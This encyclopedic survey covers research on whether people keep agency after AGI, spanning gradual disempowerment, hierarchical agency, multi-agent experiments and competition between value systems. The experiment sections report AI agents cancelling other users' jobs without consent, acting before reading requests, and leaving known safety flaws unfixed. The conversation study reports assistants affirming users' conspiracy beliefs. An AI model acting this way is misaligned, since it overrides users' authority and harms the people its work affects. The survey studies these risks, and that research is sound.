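# Stable arrangements of society after AGI that preserve human agency

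## The question and how it arose

Research on post-AGI equilibria is about whether people could keep steering their societies once AI systems do nearly all work better than people do. The subject overlaps with AI safety, economics and political theory. It has had this name only since 2025, and much of its literature consists of essays and talks. Many of these come from the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague and from its collaborators in Toronto and elsewhere. The group's founding agenda, from 2022, already concerned systems made up of humans and AIs.

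Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful thinking people do. A stable equilibrium is an arrangement that the actors within it lack sufficient reason or power to leave, and that recovers from small disturbances. Such an arrangement need not be good, and a competent tyranny could qualify. Human agency is people's continuing ability to influence their economy, state and culture. People can be well provided for without having this ability.

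People can be well provided for and still have no influence over their government. Suppose that machines run a country's farms, factories and ministries, and that the government pays every resident a comfortable income out of taxes on AI companies. Residents eat well, see good doctors and vote every four years. Then the government halves the payment. Residents have no influence with which to oppose the cut, and they had none while they were comfortable. They cannot strike because nobody employs them, and they cannot withhold taxes because they pay none that matter. The police are machines and do not hesitate over an order as a conscript might. An election is still due, but a government that needs nothing from its voters loses little by ignoring the result.

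### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) gave this worry its present name. Most earlier work on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with deliberate misuse or with a misaligned system that seizes control abruptly. The paper's scenario requires only that AI keeps improving and that people and institutions respond to ordinary incentives.

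Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want, for two reasons. The explicit reason is that people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. The implicit reason is that these systems run on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit reason may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

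In the economy, businesses cater to people because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and around 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, a share that has held for over a century. If AI does the work instead, income will no longer go mainly to workers, and without redistribution on an unprecedented scale they will also lose their influence as consumers. Firms have strong reasons to replace workers with AI. A company that insists on close human oversight will lose ground to competitors that do not. Software can be copied cheaply, while a person takes years to train, and employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules that do not apply to software. The expectation of automation also discourages people from learning skills that a machine may soon have.

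States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed rulers towards schooling, political rights and more responsive institutions. The closest precedent they give for a state without this need is the rentier state, which gets its income from oil or similar sources and so has less need to listen to its citizens. Taxes on AI profits would work like oil revenue. AI in the police and army would also remove two old limits on rulers, the risk that the security forces will change sides and the risk that an individual officer will refuse an order.

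The argument about culture is evolutionary. Ideas and practices have always needed people to adopt them and pass them on, and those that ruined their adherents tended to disappear with them. This roughly limited how harmful an ideology could become. AI systems that write, spread and select cultural material could keep an idea going regardless of its effect on people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't count on one system to keep the others in check, because systems can influence each other against human interests as well as for them. The state could, for instance, tax and redistribute what the economy no longer pays in wages, but companies already use money to shape laws and public opinion, and they could spend more on it. If the state did support everyone, people would depend on it economically while it no longer depended on them. Their position would then rest on politics staying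 responsive, just as the pressures on politics grow. And because the incentive to replace people exists throughout society, no part of society is exempt from it and able to protect the rest.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two end points. Under relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth while their share of decisions shrinks towards zero, as in the example above. Under absolute disempowerment, AI activity raises the price of land, energy and materials beyond what people can afford, and they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, even if living standards stay intact, and think it could end in extinction.

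This argument is conceptual, with historical illustrations. Its one quantitative element is a simplified curve, modelled on economists' simulations, that shows wages rising for a while and then collapsing before automation is complete. The curve concerns only pay and doesn't test the political steps of the argument. Those steps all depend on the inference that institutions will serve people less if they need them less. Rentier states provide some support for this inference, but the support is limited because they all still had to recruit human police, clerks and soldiers.

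The remedies fall into four groups. The first is measurement of AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that people still produce, and the complexity of legislation. The second is restraint, through compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect restraint to be mostly a stopgap, because the incentive to evade a rule grows with the value the rule gives up, and a country that holds back alone may fall behind those that do not. The third group would strengthen people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws and AI outputs that people can understand, and AI delegates that bargain on a person's behalf. The fourth is basic research on how to align a whole civilisation of people and machines,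 a field that hardly exists. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

### Resistance, and the hope of an aligned superintelligence

Jedlička (2026) complains mainly that the people in this account do remarkably little. His critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, was published in August from the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences. He regards the scenario as technologically deterministic, because AI advances, society adjusts, and every feedback loop makes matters worse. Real societies also produce negative feedback. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and he expects them to do so again. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike over AI. Many of the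 workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

He also doubts that disempowerment would be global and uniform. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy and public debate, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary rules, so the same technology should spread at different speeds and have different effects. His term "social singularity" refers to the point at which reactions to an expected AI breakthrough become strong enough to redirect AI development before the breakthrough arrives. A forecast of disempowerment might help prevent it by provoking such reactions.

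This seriously weakens the claim that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but it does less to weaken the underlying argument. Jedlička grants that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, that suppressed revolts can entrench the existing order, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. His historical cases also come from societies in which employers and governments needed the protesters' labour, which is why strikes could work. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI removes this need, resistance has its best chance early, while human labour is still needed, and the useful question is whether it could create institutions that survive afterwards. Jedlička doesn't propose such an institution or set out to, since he presents his mechanisms as a way to widen the range of scenarios, not as a predictive model.

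Uneven diffusion also has both benefits and risks. A cautious bloc might preserve its citizens' influence and set an example, but it might also end up poorer and weaker than its rivals. That risk makes Kulveit and colleagues doubt unilateral restraint.

Some people in online discussions give a more optimistic reply. They argue that all that matters is whether the first superintelligence, an AI far beyond people in every field, is aligned with humanity or with a decent person. If it is, they say, it will work out the economics and politics better than any workshop could. The view has some force, because a system that clearly outclassed all its rivals could end the competition that the argument depends on and enforce agreements that people have never managed to enforce on one another.

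*Gradual Disempowerment* holds that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not sufficient, because every system can do as its owner asks while their combined actions move society away from what people want. The essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats disempowerment as the baseline even after developers have solved alignment to a given user and developer, because people would voluntarily hand over more and more power. The outcome also depends on whom the AI serves. If there are many powerful AIs, each loyal to its own company or government, competition continues and so does the pressure to remove slow human judgement. A single dominant AI loyal to everyone may end that competition, but people could then steer only as far as it let them. Such an arrangement might be stable and kind without preserving human agency, so its builders would have to settle in advance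 whether it would.

### Disempowerment in conversations with AI

Very little data bears on this. The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain did this research at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their co-authors Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

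They measured what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values. For example, an AI assistant could disempower a resident who is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. It could persuade her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking growth above nature when she does not really think so, or draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she submits because she is short of time.

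The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mostly rated the potential for such distortion. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human rater's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

Severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer but still appeared in more than 0.01%. In typical cases, an assistant confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, or wrote out romantic messages word for word over dozens of exchanges. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations,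 distorted actions in 0.018%, and no distorted value judgements. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, since few people return to a chat to report regret. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software, which accounted for some 40% of use.

To measure changes over time, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, which is a concern for companies that train models on user approval. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but the researchers do not attribute it to them. People may have grown more willing to confide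 in an assistant, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models also draw fewer complaints about plain mistakes, which by itself makes every other kind of conversation a larger share of the sample.

So the trend may not hold even for Claude's users as a whole, let alone for society. The study covers one company's product and doesn't follow users from one conversation to the next. It also doesn't compare Claude's influence with that of friends, newspapers or therapists on the same people. A larger, conceptual gap is that, by the researchers' definition, a person can see the world accurately, hold authentic values and act on them, and still live in a world that does not conform to those values. The residents in the earlier example could all meet these three conditions on the day the government halves their income. The researchers suggest, but do not test, a link between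 the two kinds of disempowerment: teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete unaided people before autonomous AIs do, and if the output of such teams no longer expresses human values, the economy and culture will drift away from those values too.

### Three workshops

The first workshop on the question took place in Vancouver on 14 July 2025, during the machine-learning conference ICML. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, lists Duvenaud, Douglas, Nora Ammann and Jan Kulveit as organisers, all four of them co-authors of *Gradual Disempowerment*. The announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, put five questions to the participants:

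- Would it be enough, for solving global coordination problems, to align individual AIs with individual people?
- Will agency tend to move to ever larger scales, exist at several scales at once, or do something else?
- Do future civilisations have several basins of attraction, that is, qualitatively different end states towards which they might drift?
- Must Malthusian conditions, in which populations grow until they exhaust their resources, make it hard to keep values that are idiosyncratic and do not help anyone compete?
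- What evidence could show which path the world is on?

Joe Carlsmith's keynote addressed the fourth, asking whether good values can survive open competition. The shorter talks ranged from corporate law to AI-enabled authoritarianism. Schaeffer said he could not tell whether one of them, on how technology can erode welfare by favouring harsher institutions, was "full of platitudes" or "clearly wrong".

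Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that no one had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He wished the organisers had pressed speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. He had hoped the event would make more people realise that no plan exists, but feared it might instead give the impression that experts were calmly handling the matter.

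Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025) called a second meeting for 3 December 2025 in San Diego, on the first day of the NeurIPS conference. In their announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, they asked participants to assume that AI will be transformative and that people will be able to control or align it, and then to consider what comes next. Not all participants believed the second assumption. Douglas later described a productive tension between those who think alignment is easy and want to get on with the remaining problems, and those who think it is hard and hope that examining those problems will persuade people to halt AGI altogether. He also concluded that a global basic income would be enormously expensive, which a commenter on his account disputed. He wrote that nobody had good answers to the main question, but that participants had at least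 begun to converge on some useful ways to approach it. One attendee was less positive, saying that there had been fairly little specific discussion of economics and politics, mostly because it is nobody's job to think about them.

The third workshop was scheduled for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. It seems to have left no public report or recordings, so its talks are known only by title. They include Paul Christiano's "A typical, reasonably-good future", Samuel Hammond's "Post-AGI Statecraft" and David Krueger's "The Mechanics of Pausing AGI". The announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, lists political economy, the role of AI, and cultural and moral change as the main themes. The political economy theme includes the question of whether any equilibrium preserves human values that confer no competitive advantage. The organisers had put much the same question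 to the Vancouver meeting ten months earlier.

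## Can a whole society be aligned? Agents made of agents

The organisers of the Vancouver workshop asked whether aligning each AI with one person would be enough. ACS had taken up a version of this question three years earlier. Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak, the core of the group, set out its agenda with Gavin Leech in *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* (2022). They start from the "alignment interface", the boundary between two systems with different goals, such as an AI and its developers, a company and its government, or two rival governments. Most researchers study a single interface, typically the one between the first powerful AI and its creators. They leave out the others because they assume that these are separate problems or that an aligned AGI will solve them.

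Kulveit and Gavenčiak think it is quite possible that the problems interact strongly. An AI that understands people well and is good at persuading them might do exactly what its owner asks, so the interface between the two looks fine. But it could also change how elections and diplomacy work, and the new politics could then affect which AIs companies build and whom those AIs serve.

Part of the agenda concerns principals, the people or groups an AI is supposed to serve, that have internal conflicts. In a toy model, a principal has several parts with different wants, a shared picture of the world, and a procedure such as voting that turns the wants into decisions. An AI could act on the result of the vote or try to give each part some of what it wants, and these can require different actions. Kulveit and Gavenčiak warn that even an apparently aligned AI may have a reason to make its principal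 more consistent. This could mean pressure on a person torn between career and family to give one of them up, or on a minority in a divided country to stop disagreeing.

They also want to study ecosystems of AI services in which no single system is strong enough to take over. The danger there is in what the services do together. For instance, patterns that nobody designed could begin to sustain themselves and pursue their own goals. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) develops a similar idea, that AIs which each fall short of AGI could form a group agent with beliefs and motives that differ from its members'.

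### Wholes and parts

The most ambitious part of the agenda is hierarchical agency, the relation between an agent and the agents it is made of. Kulveit explains it in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), an edited conversation with the AI model Claude. To decide whether a group counts as an agent, he uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts on them sensibly. This usually works for a company, because "it wants to enter the Asian market" predicts a lot of what it does. It fails for a crowd in a shopping mall, because the shoppers' individual errands predict the crowd's movements better. Hierarchical agency concerns cases where the stance works for both the group and its members, as with a company and its staff.

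The test is practical, and Kulveit admits he has no satisfactory account of what makes a group a real superagent. Hallgren (2025) likewise argues in *Open Questions In Collective Agency* that no theory can yet predict when a collection of parts will become an agent, or how robust that agent will be.

Game theory describes relations between agents at the same level, such as two firms or two states, and gives exact meanings to words like "threat" and "defection". No comparable mathematics exists for relations between a whole and its parts, although people often describe them informally. They say, for example, that a movement is turning its followers into cultists, or that a team and its company are fighting over an employee's loyalty. Kulveit compares this with the time before game theory, when knowledge about conflict was scattered across military manuals, gambling and board games, and few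 people expected mathematics to unify it.

He sets three requirements for a formalism:

- Wholes and parts must be the same type of object, so that the theory applies at every scale.
- It must be expressive enough for real situations, such as a conflict between levels or a superagent that gains agency at its subagents' expense.
- Its objects must represent intentions, meaning something like beliefs and goals.

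Social choice theory, the mathematics of voting and collective preference, represents what individuals want and how their wants combine, but not how the collective reshapes its members. Cartesian frames, devised by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, describe an agent by the options open to it and what each would lead to in each possible environment. They suit actions better than beliefs or goals. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience that Kulveit discusses in AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), comes closer to describing agents made of agents. It treats a goal as a kind of prediction that the agent makes true by acting instead of revising it. Beliefs and goals are therefore the same type of object, and signals pass both up and down between levels. But active inference has no way to represent goals inside one agent bargaining with or outmanoeuvring each other, as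 separate agents do.

Suppose a company wants its staff to be more loyal. It houses them on a campus, pays part of their salary in shares that they lose if they leave, and fills their evenings with team events. After five years hardly anyone quits, few employees have friends elsewhere, and most sincerely believe in the company's mission. The company can now make long plans and rely on people to carry them out, which makes it more of an agent, but its employees have lost some of their own agency because they have fewer options and fewer independent opinions. The company has also changed what its employees want, so their satisfaction is partly its doing. An economist who models the job as a contract and asks whether both sides gain could miss this, because such models usually take the employees' preferences as given.

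Kulveit hopes most for a formalism that could express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He compares this to how people treat their own conflicting motives. Some suppress them in a kind of internal dictatorship, while he tries to get his desires to cooperate and "trust the whole". He doesn't define kindness, but in the example it would have to mean more than good pay. The company would have to judge its treatment of an employee partly by the goals she had when she joined. She would need to be able to skip the evening events, or leave, without losing more than she could bear. She might still come to share the mission, but only through experience and argument that she would approve of if she saw how they had changed her. A state that shapes its citizens' opinions would have to meet similar conditions.

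Companies may also benefit from leaving their staff some independence. Bennett (2024) links the adaptability of living things to the way control is delegated among cells, organs and whole organisms, all of which adapt. If companies are similar, those with docile staff will cope badly with change. This benefit lasts only while staff do the company's thinking, so the automation involved in gradual disempowerment would remove it.

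### Formal progress

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, is trying to build a scale-free theory, called coalitional agency, that applies to parts of a mind as well as to people, companies and countries. According to a standard theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, a group of rational agents that merges into one should maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Ngo objects that such a sum leaves no room for fairness. If Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, the merged agent either gives all the cake to one of them or does not care who gets it. Ngo would have them bargain over a procedure in which neither gains by cheating, such as "I cut, you choose". A critic replied that Alice and Bob should be happy to give all the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, since each gets more on average that way. Ngo answered that both would then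 have a reason to lie about the costs, and that the loser would want to back out. He describes the theory as vague and tentative.

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) prove some results for a simplified case. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes the agent favours more. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of its probability. They combine agents by logarithmic pooling: for each outcome, they raise each agent's probability to the power of that agent's weight, multiply the results, and rescale the products so that they add up to one across all outcomes. An agent gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

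For example, two agents, A and B, with equal weights both strongly favour Italian food but have different second choices:

| | A alone | B alone | Logarithmic pool | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 90% | 90% | 93.75% | 90% |
| Thai | 9% | 1% | 3.125% | 5% |
| Indian | 1% | 9% | 3.125% | 5% |
| Expected utility for each agent | −0.358 | −0.358 | −0.318 | −0.445 |

Both agents gain from the logarithmic pool because it concentrates on what they share, but they lose from the simple average. Lee and colleagues prove that simple averaging can never benefit some members without hurting others. Logarithmic pooling can't do this either when there are only two possible outcomes. With three or more, it can make every member better off, though for some sets of agents no choice of weights achieves this.

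This satisfies Kulveit's first requirement, since the whole is a distribution like its parts, and largely satisfies the third. It doesn't satisfy the second, because the pool has no goals concerning its members and no way to change them, so it can't describe the company that breeds loyalty. The theorems show when agents can benefit from forming a whole, but not how the whole will treat them afterwards. Lee and colleagues apply them to competing tendencies inside language models, and nobody has yet applied them to a society.

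### Objections to the approach

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, rejected the agenda in a comment on the 2022 announcement. He wrote that the interface between developers and a single AI is vastly harder and deadlier than all the others, and that nobody has a plan for it. In his view, skill in politics does not help anyone build a very intelligent system that doesn't kill people. He suspected that researchers were moving to questions that merely looked more solvable.

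Kulveit attributed the disagreement to different views of how continuous AI progress will be. Yudkowsky, as Kulveit understood him, expects a sharp boundary between weak, harmless systems and strong, lethal ones, after which one AI determines the outcome. Kulveit expects mostly gradual change, in which the strongest AI remains weaker than the rest of the world combined and politics becomes strange well before AGI. Much of the alignment work would then happen inside companies, partly done by AIs, while governments and the public tried to influence it. Another commenter doubted that continuity explained the disagreement. Yudkowsky's objection is mainly about what to work on first. If he is right, failure at the developers' interface would make the other interfaces irrelevant, but success there would still leave their problems to be solved.

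A commenter on the 2024 conversation asked whether only the alignment of the agents at the top of the hierarchy matters. Kulveit replied that "top" in his sense has nothing to do with power. A university's Tea Appreciation Society is a superagent with respect to its members, though it is much weaker than they are. Similarly, a state could contain an AI more powerful than itself, so aligning the state would not determine what the AI does, and aligning the AI would not determine what the state does.

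The same commenter thought the frame unhelpful. He said that a single human mind is poorly described as several agents, that this idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that the parts of the first AGIs won't be agents either. He also worried that alignment researchers rely too much on mathematics, whereas people understand economies and nations by combining many partial tools. Kulveit disagreed about minds and AGI. He defended mathematics by arguing that a goal written in ordinary words depends on how a model understands those words, which may shift under heavy training, while an equation stays the same. The objection about minds matters less for societies, since their parts are people, who are clearly agents. Scale-freedom is more doubtful there. Another commenter pointed out that in physics the rules governing small parts often don't carry over to the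 whole, and a nation may not behave like a large committee.

### Aligning institutions along with AI

Other researchers start with existing institutions instead of waiting for a general theory. Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute presented one such programme in Vancouver, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, sets it out at length. Lowe and his colleagues, like Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think that aligning each AI with its operator is not enough. Lowe's group wants to align AIs and institutions together, from the individual user up to markets and governments.

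They see much of the problem as a loss of information. A user wants meaningful connection, the platform records this as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Preferences cannot repair the loss, because they show what someone chose but not why. A person who puts career before relationships has the same recorded preference whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. Written principles are too loose. If an AI is told to "be helpful" and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, it could reasonably provide them, refuse, or explain the concepts.

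Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict the form a value can take without deciding which values people should hold, much as grammar restricts sentences. One such model counts something as a value only if people use it to make choices and care about it for more than its usefulness, so "acquiring wealth" doesn't qualify. In an earlier study of this model, Klingefjord and colleagues asked people how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. An AI interviewer led participants from positions such as "pro-life" to what they would pay attention to when advising her, such as whether she could consult mentors she trusted. Participants then judged which values would be wiser to follow in that case, and an algorithm used these judgements to find the group's wisest values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and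 its result fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging evidence that a divided public can accept such a procedure, but it doesn't show that an AI or a ministry would act on the result.

For the economy, Edelman and colleagues suggest AI intermediaries that bargain for thousands of consumers at once. An intermediary would pay a fitness company according to its members' lasting vitality rather than for their subscriptions. This does more than inform consumers, because it gives companies a financial reason to serve them well. It requires a measure of vitality that companies can't manipulate, and consumers who still have money to bargain with. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

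*Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025) briefly describes three other Vancouver talks on related proposals. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation wants to upgrade democratic institutions so that they can withstand pressure from AI development, for example with AI delegates for citizens and new ways to coordinate. Kirthana Singh Khurana, a legal scholar at the University of British Columbia, treats corporations as test cases for alignment, since lawmakers have long tried to keep them aligned with the public good. An audience member suggested studying how companies drift away from their shareholders' interests and which countermeasures have worked. Corporate history offers far more cases than the history of AI, but those companies all needed human staff who could object, leak documents or quit.

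Ngo accepts that future beings will differ enormously in power and intelligence, so he aims for "healthy asymmetric" relations, like those between parents and children. According to Schaeffer, when someone asked how such love and care could begin, Ngo said that an earlier version of his vision had been an aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable agents counted. He said that fitting modern egalitarianism into it was new ground and needed a lot of work. The comparison with parents partly explains what it would mean for a whole to be kind to its parts. However, children eventually gain control of their own lives, and people who live among much more capable AIs might never do so.

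### Two experiments with teams of AI agents

Experiments on the Vancouver question have begun only recently, and on a small scale. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when several users share a resource and each has their own AI agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for merging code before a deadline, patients shared a clinic's full calendar, and friends shared a food order or a holiday booking. In every scenario, the users could not all get everything they wanted. The study compared two arrangements, one in which each user had an agent that could message the other agents, and one in which a single coordinating agent served all the users.

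The coordinator did better overall in every setting. In the food and travel scenarios it honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. For two Claude models, the average results in the other settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome, were:

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
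| Code merging | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

The causes varied. When teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent. Groups where this happened usually scored higher, so the total could improve at the expense of individual users. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when their agents could not message one another and relied on shared patient notes. In the food and travel scenarios, the agent placing the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before reading the request.

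Paliskara and colleagues fixed much of this. In the clinic, firmer instructions to book urgent patients and act on what other callers said raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's score, so separate loyalties don't have to lead to bad results. The coordinator also had an advantage unrelated to loyalty, because it received every user's request directly. The study does show that capable agents, each working for its own user, can leave the group worse off even when compromises are available.

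*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams with no conflict between users. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model and worked towards the same goals. In one task, an AI manager and eight AI programmers built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. The second task was to build a news recommender that balanced views against misinformation, and there Mythos Preview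 had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another kind of team.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Agents that each wrote one module seldom tested the whole program, and when they noticed that it would miss patients, they were less likely than the single agent to fix it. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the five models, but fell to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fitted the recommender less well.

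Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the whole program and could change anyone's work. In the sepsis task, this restored teams to the single agent's level of safety. It also worked best when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams that shared a computing budget also did better with a lead told to prioritise the most valuable jobs. In each case, though, the experimenters had created the team, chosen its lead and set the lead's goal. Paliskara and colleagues caution that systems which arise on their own may have no lead. A society that appointed one would have to give it power over everyone else's agents, and citizens would then need a way to correct or remove it.

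## Can human values survive open competition?

A society that aligns its institutions and its AIs still has to live alongside others that want different things. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this problem in his Vancouver keynote, "Can Goodness Compete?", and in a longer version in San Francisco the same month. He worries that the most powerful agents win competitions, whether or not they are good. Leisure, beauty, care for the weak and perhaps consciousness use resources that a rival could put into growth. If every sacrifice of such things makes an agent a little more likely to win, a long competition could leave none of them.

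Carlsmith doesn't expect human labour to compete, and he puts little hope in a lasting demand for human priests and poets. But he separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to watch over their children at night, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' care directs it, and the children are what they value. After AGI, an AI could earn money and even fight wars for a person, who would spend the money on family, friends or art. Carlsmith finds this picture strange, and it assumes that people can direct the AI. If they can, human values might stay competitive long after human labour stops being competitive.

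It may be harder to direct an AI towards good ends than towards other ends, for instance because clicks are easier to measure than wellbeing. Carlsmith assumes that researchers have removed this difficulty, and asks whether good values would still be a competitive disadvantage.

### Races and rival aims

Some competitions leave every party worse off. Two countries that fear each other build large arsenals, though both would rather keep small ones and spend the money elsewhere. In a race to settle space, each party might use up much of what it reaches to get to the next place first. Since every party would prefer an agreement, coordination can solve these cases, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make it easier. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) suggests that one way rivals could coordinate is to jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise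 and give those systems the military power to enforce it.

Other conflicts would remain even if nobody wasted anything. The strategy-stealing assumption, which Paul Christiano brought into discussions of AI, is that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage because they can copy whatever their competitors do. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy beings and another with paperclips. Both first need energy, factories and weapons, so they can behave identically until the end, when each uses what it has gathered for its own goal.

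Copying may not work against agents that value growth for its own sake. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* reports that Carlsmith asked whether anyone can compete with such "locusts", a term he later regretted because it makes them sound like pests. A power-maximiser might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wants paperclips would rather turn that galaxy into paperclips, so it would gladly sign a treaty against burning it. The power-maximiser has no reason to sign, because it wants to consume and arm. Its rivals must either match it, and destroy what they care about, or fall behind.

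Carlsmith lists several other ways in which the assumption can fail:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal when their rivals do not.
- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, but that is a small sample of the political systems that might be possible.
- Good agents may have something fragile to protect, such as human bodies.
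- An agent that doesn't care what its successors value saves the cost of keeping them loyal.
- Some values may spread more easily by persuasion than others.
- Agents that reflect less may move faster, even if they make mistakes by their own standards.

A listener objected that many of these handicaps could also affect bad agents. Carlsmith agreed that his argument let him choose the competitor, and that a real contest may never produce the one value system that beats all good ones. He still sees a steady pressure towards power-maximising, because an agent may gain an advantage by starting to value money or influence for its own sake.

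### How much a small advantage matters

Suppose, for example, that power-maximisers start with 1% of all resources and that their holdings grow 1% faster per period than everyone else's. The ratio of their holdings to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.01 each period. The two are equal after n periods, where 1.01ⁿ = 99, which gives n ≈ 462. After another 462 periods, the power-maximisers own about 99% of all resources.

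If expansion ends after 100 periods because everything within reach has an owner, and owners need few resources to defend their holdings, the power-maximisers stay at about 2.7%. The other agents can then stop racing and spend their resources on what they value. But if attack takes fewer resources than defence, power-maximisers can keep growing by conquest, and everyone else has to keep putting resources into weapons. The balance between attack and defence therefore helps determine whether the power-maximisers' small advantage has time to compound.

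One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%, and estimated that ignoring power-maximisers would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Places in space are far apart, so whoever reaches one first can hold it with a small share of its resources unless an attacker sends far more. But the same reader noted that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets, and that an attacker might be able to set off chain reactions that destroy stars. These are guesses about the engineering of a distant future, and Carlsmith was surprised at how confidently people make them. The argument from distance also does not apply to Earth, where any competition after AGI would begin.

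### Limits on competition and their dangers

When good agents cannot safely copy their rivals, the classic answer is to prevent or constrain the competition, as Schaeffer noted at the keynote. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this. A society could forbid anyone to create agents with power-maximising values, or limit military build-up, reproduction, technological progress and the settlement of space.

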